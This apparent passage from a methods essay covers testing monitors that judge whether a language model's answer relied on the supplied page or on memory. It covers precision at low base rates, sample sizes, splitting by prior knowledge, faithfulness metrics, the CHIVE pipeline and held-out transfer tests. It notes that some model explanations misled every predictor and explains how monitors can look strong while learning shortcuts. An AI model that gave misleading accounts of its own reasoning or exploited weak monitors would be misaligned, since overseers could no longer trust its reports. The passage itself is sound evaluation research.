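
The last version changes evidence that should not affect the answer, such as the price. If the answer stays 2007 when the price changes, the monitor should report that the answer did not depend on the price. If changing the price almost never changes the model's answer, the tester can add more tempting distractions, such as the misleading sentences in *MedMisBench*, to collect enough cases where irrelevant evidence did change it.

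The tester then divides the questions in half. Developers train the monitor and choose its cut-off on the first half, and the tester uses the second only for the final score. All five versions of a question must go into the same half, along with any other question about the same page. Otherwise, a monitor could learn from one version that the model keeps answering 2007 regardless of what the page says, and apply that result to another version. Error estimates should treat each question as one unit, because its five versions are not independent.

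### Why most alarms can be wrong

The second half has 500 decided cases, in which 50 answers ignored the page and 450 used it. Suppose the monitor flags 40 of the 50 (80 percent) and 90 of the 450 (20 percent). It has raised 130 alarms, of which 40 are right, so its precision is 31 percent. If π is the share of answers that ignore their evidence, s the share of these that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

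precision = πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f].

| Share of answers that ignore their evidence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 8% |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows. It would be about 0.88 if the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, and many papers would present that as a strong result. AUROC compares one ignored case with one used case at a time, so it doesn't reflect the nine-to-one ratio of used to ignored cases. A tester who balances the set to get more positives will measure a precision of 80 percent and needs to recalculate it for the rate of ignored cases expected in use.

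The undecided cases also affect the estimate of precision. If the monitor performed as well on them as on the decided cases, its precision would be 26 percent at a true rate of 8 percent and 61 percent at a true rate of 28 percent.

Rare positives also limited the best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested. At most 45 percent of its alarms were correct. It reached that precision on Qwen2.5-14B, where its AUROC was 0.74. Its AUROC was higher on the smallest model, at 0.88, but its precision was lower because answers from memory were about eleven times rarer.

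Whether 31 percent is good enough depends on the cost of each error. If missing an ignored case is c times as costly as a false alarm, Abbas and colleagues show that flagging is worthwhile only when

precision > 1 ÷ (1 + c).

At 31 percent, a missed case must therefore be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless check. With c = 3, the best flagging policy would have cut the total loss from missed cases and needless checks by 32 percent on Qwen2.5-14B, but would not have reduced it on three of the other five models.

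The tester also needs a good estimate of the rate π, which is hard to get from the monitor's scores. When Abbas and colleagues tried to infer π from the distribution of scores, they overestimated it substantially. Even with 150 labeled cases, the error was 4.2 percentage points, which is large when π may be below 10 percent.

### How many cases the test needs

With 50 positive cases, the 95 percent margin of error on a catch rate of 80 percent is roughly

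1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.11.

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 246 positive cases. If one answer in ten ignores the page, that means about 2,460 decided questions in the final half alone.

Small samples can make a useless tool look promising. In Abbas and colleagues' study, one entailment checker had an AUROC of 0.65 on the smallest model, but there were only six positive cases, and the interval ran from 0.41 to 0.89.

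Comparing two monitors on the same cases helps because neither gets an easier set. But if the second monitor catches the same 40 cases as the first and four more, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

### Splitting the score by what the model already knew

The runs without a page show which dates the model can give unaided, so the tester can score those questions separately. Abbas and colleagues' detector on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.776 before this split, 0.651 on the questions the model could answer unaided, and 0.812 on the rest.

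The overall score is much higher than 0.651 because AUROC also compares answers about facts the model knew with answers about facts it didn't. The 35 answers from memory and 390 answers from the passages form 13,650 pairs. In 42 percent of them, the model knew the fact in the answer from memory but not the fact in the answer from the passages. A detector that measures only familiarity would rank all of these pairs correctly. The 41 percent of pairs in which the model knew both facts are the best test of whether a detector measures evidence use. The score of 0.812 is unreliable because it is based on only six answers from memory.

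Questions about known and unknown facts may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for comparing fictitious documents with unrelated factual ones, which leaves the cause of any gap unclear. The tester can avoid this by pairing the iPhone question with one about an invented phone, using the same page layout and the same sentence about the launch.

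Pooling can also hide a failure. Ridder and colleagues tested the text-only detector LettuceDetect on questions about popular subjects. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the context contradicted the model's memory and 0.97 when the two agreed, but 0.31 when there was no context, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The pooled AUROC was 0.74.

### Explanations with a known correct answer

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* builds test cases for metrics meant to measure whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning. It creates two edited versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

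A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Choosing at random gives 0.5. The paper tested seven metrics on two models and four tasks, and none beat chance in all eight tests. The most consistent metric, which rewords the explanation and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than chance in five. Another, which replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much the answer's probability changes, scored 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B on fact-checking but 0.28 for Gemma-2-9B on the same task.

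Some metrics scored almost zero, which can happen even if they never rate an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one. They give only yes-or-no verdicts, which often produce ties, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Using a continuous score raised the dots metric from 0.008 to 0.824 on the same task. The paper concludes that continuous metrics are more diagnostic, but much of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Counting a tie as half a success, as AUROC does, would make the comparison fairer.

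The labels also depend on the edits having worked. The paper checked this by measuring whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did so in fact-checking, but less than half the time in a task about analogies, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. High scores on the analogy task, including one of 0.94, are therefore hard to interpret.

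In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact in the prompt, so the design is easy to adapt for evidence-use monitors. In the earlier *Dragonball* example, the page can name either Toriyama or Miyazaki as the creator, and the answer is Japan either way. A good monitor should identify which name the model relied on.

### CHIVE and the missing middle

The earlier experiment with renamed parameters comes from CHIVE, a pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026. CHIVE finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests its causes. A language model picks out unexpected behavior from 30 responses to each prompt. An agent then edits the prompt in about 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior recurs. Another model judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behavior.

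The labels come from the experiments, not from the explanation. Each claim is that a certain edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Under the thresholds given earlier, a claim is true if the measured change is 50 points or more, false if it is 15 or less, and gets no label if it falls in between.

Researchers used 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether each claim was true, first from the conversation alone and then with a tool.

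| What Opus 4.8 could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle (answers questions about the activity) | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder (describes the activity in prose) | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder (lists active features) | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and the result was similar with two other predictors and with Qwen3-8B as the target. Every test of a monitor should include a baseline that reads only the text. Without one, a developer could have reported the 0.81 for a white-box tool as an impressive result, even though the tool added nothing. The tools probably failed partly because they described the edited feature and the behavior but almost never linked them. The prose descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

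Dropping the middle band makes the labels more reliable. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 30 responses will differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time. They will almost never differ by as much as 50, so chance is very unlikely to produce a "true" label.

Excluding edits with intermediate effects makes the test easier. Suppose 100 edits include 35 with large effects, 35 with small ones and 30 in between. A monitor that gets all the clear cases right and guesses on the rest would be 100 percent accurate on the published set but about 85 percent accurate on all the edits. The excluded band also contains some edits that eliminate a behavior entirely, because a behavior with a rate of 30 percent can drop by only 30 points. A test set for monitors should keep these cases, label them "undecided" and include their measured rates,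 and anyone using it should report how the monitor scores them.

Selecting cases can also change the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues found that models' own explanations of odd behavior did not help others predict what the models would do after an edit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations did help, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real records such as those of heart patients. They measured

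(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved. It was 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, although 5 to 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors. Decisions based on a short list of patient details are probably easier to explain than strange behavior in a long conversation. The same formula could measure how much a monitor adds to a text-only baseline.

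### Testing on unfamiliar cases

A monitor tuned on cases where the page contradicts the model's memory may learn to detect the contradiction rather than the model's use of the page. It would then have little signal in ordinary cases, where the page and memory agree.

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers on Llama-3-8B's internal activity to detect contradictions in NQ-Swap, which the classifiers did with about 80 percent accuracy, and then applied them to three sets of false or unfounded answers. They conclude that the activity behind such answers can't be reduced to signs of conflict. But the test changed both the inputs and the meaning of the label, so it doesn't isolate a failure to transfer. Also, one of the three sets contained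 only faulty answers, so a classifier that always reported a conflict would have been 100 percent accurate on it.

Ridder and colleagues' own detector scored slightly higher when the context agreed with the model's memory (0.96) than when it contradicted it (0.94). The higher score offers limited reassurance because the detector flags unsupported answers, and an answer recalled from memory counts as supported whenever the context agrees with it.

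Four held-out tests would expose different shortcuts:

| Held out | Example | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with memory | Tune on false dates, test on pages that contradict nothing | Detecting conflict |
| Edit type | Tune on changed dates, test on changed names and deleted sentences | Detecting one kind of edit |
| Modality | Tune on text, test on replaced sounds or objects | Relying on features of written pages |
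| Model | Tune on one model, test on another with new labels | Learning which facts one model knows |

For the first test, the tester can delete the launch date from the iPhone page. If the model still answers 2007, the answer came from memory, although nothing on the page contradicts it. The tester can compare this with a page about an invented phone, which gives a date the model can't have memorized. A monitor that detects only conflict would give both cases low scores. One that detects familiarity could still tell them apart, so the tester also needs the earlier split by what the model knew. When the model knows the date and the page also gives it, the tester often can't determine which source the model used, and should report the monitor's scores without marking them right or wrong.

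Deletions belong in the second test because they can make the input unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) found in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that replacing important words with a mask symbol made over 90 percent of the texts abnormally improbable to an instruction-tuned Gemma model, compared with at most 11 percent for fluent rewrites. A monitor tuned on masked text could simply learn to recognize damaged text.

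A classifier fitted to one model's hidden states usually doesn't work on another's, so for a new model or modality the tester can keep the method fixed, refit the classifier on the new model's training half and tune nothing else. *HACK* (2025), which studies errors that models make on questions they can otherwise answer correctly, suggests why refitting matters. Its classifiers' performance fell by less than 5 percent when the style of prompt changed, but a classifier trained on data not specific to the model was worse at detecting that model's errors.

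Varied training data may help with transfer. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to train two models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. Both improved on conversations from a different source and on questions with planted hints, which the training had not targeted. However, their yes-or-no verdicts could still be poor even when they ranked cases well. When asked whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer, the larger model raised no false alarms but caught only 11 percent of the cases where it would. That is about 55 percent accuracy on a balanced set. A held-out test should therefore also check whether the original cut-off still works.
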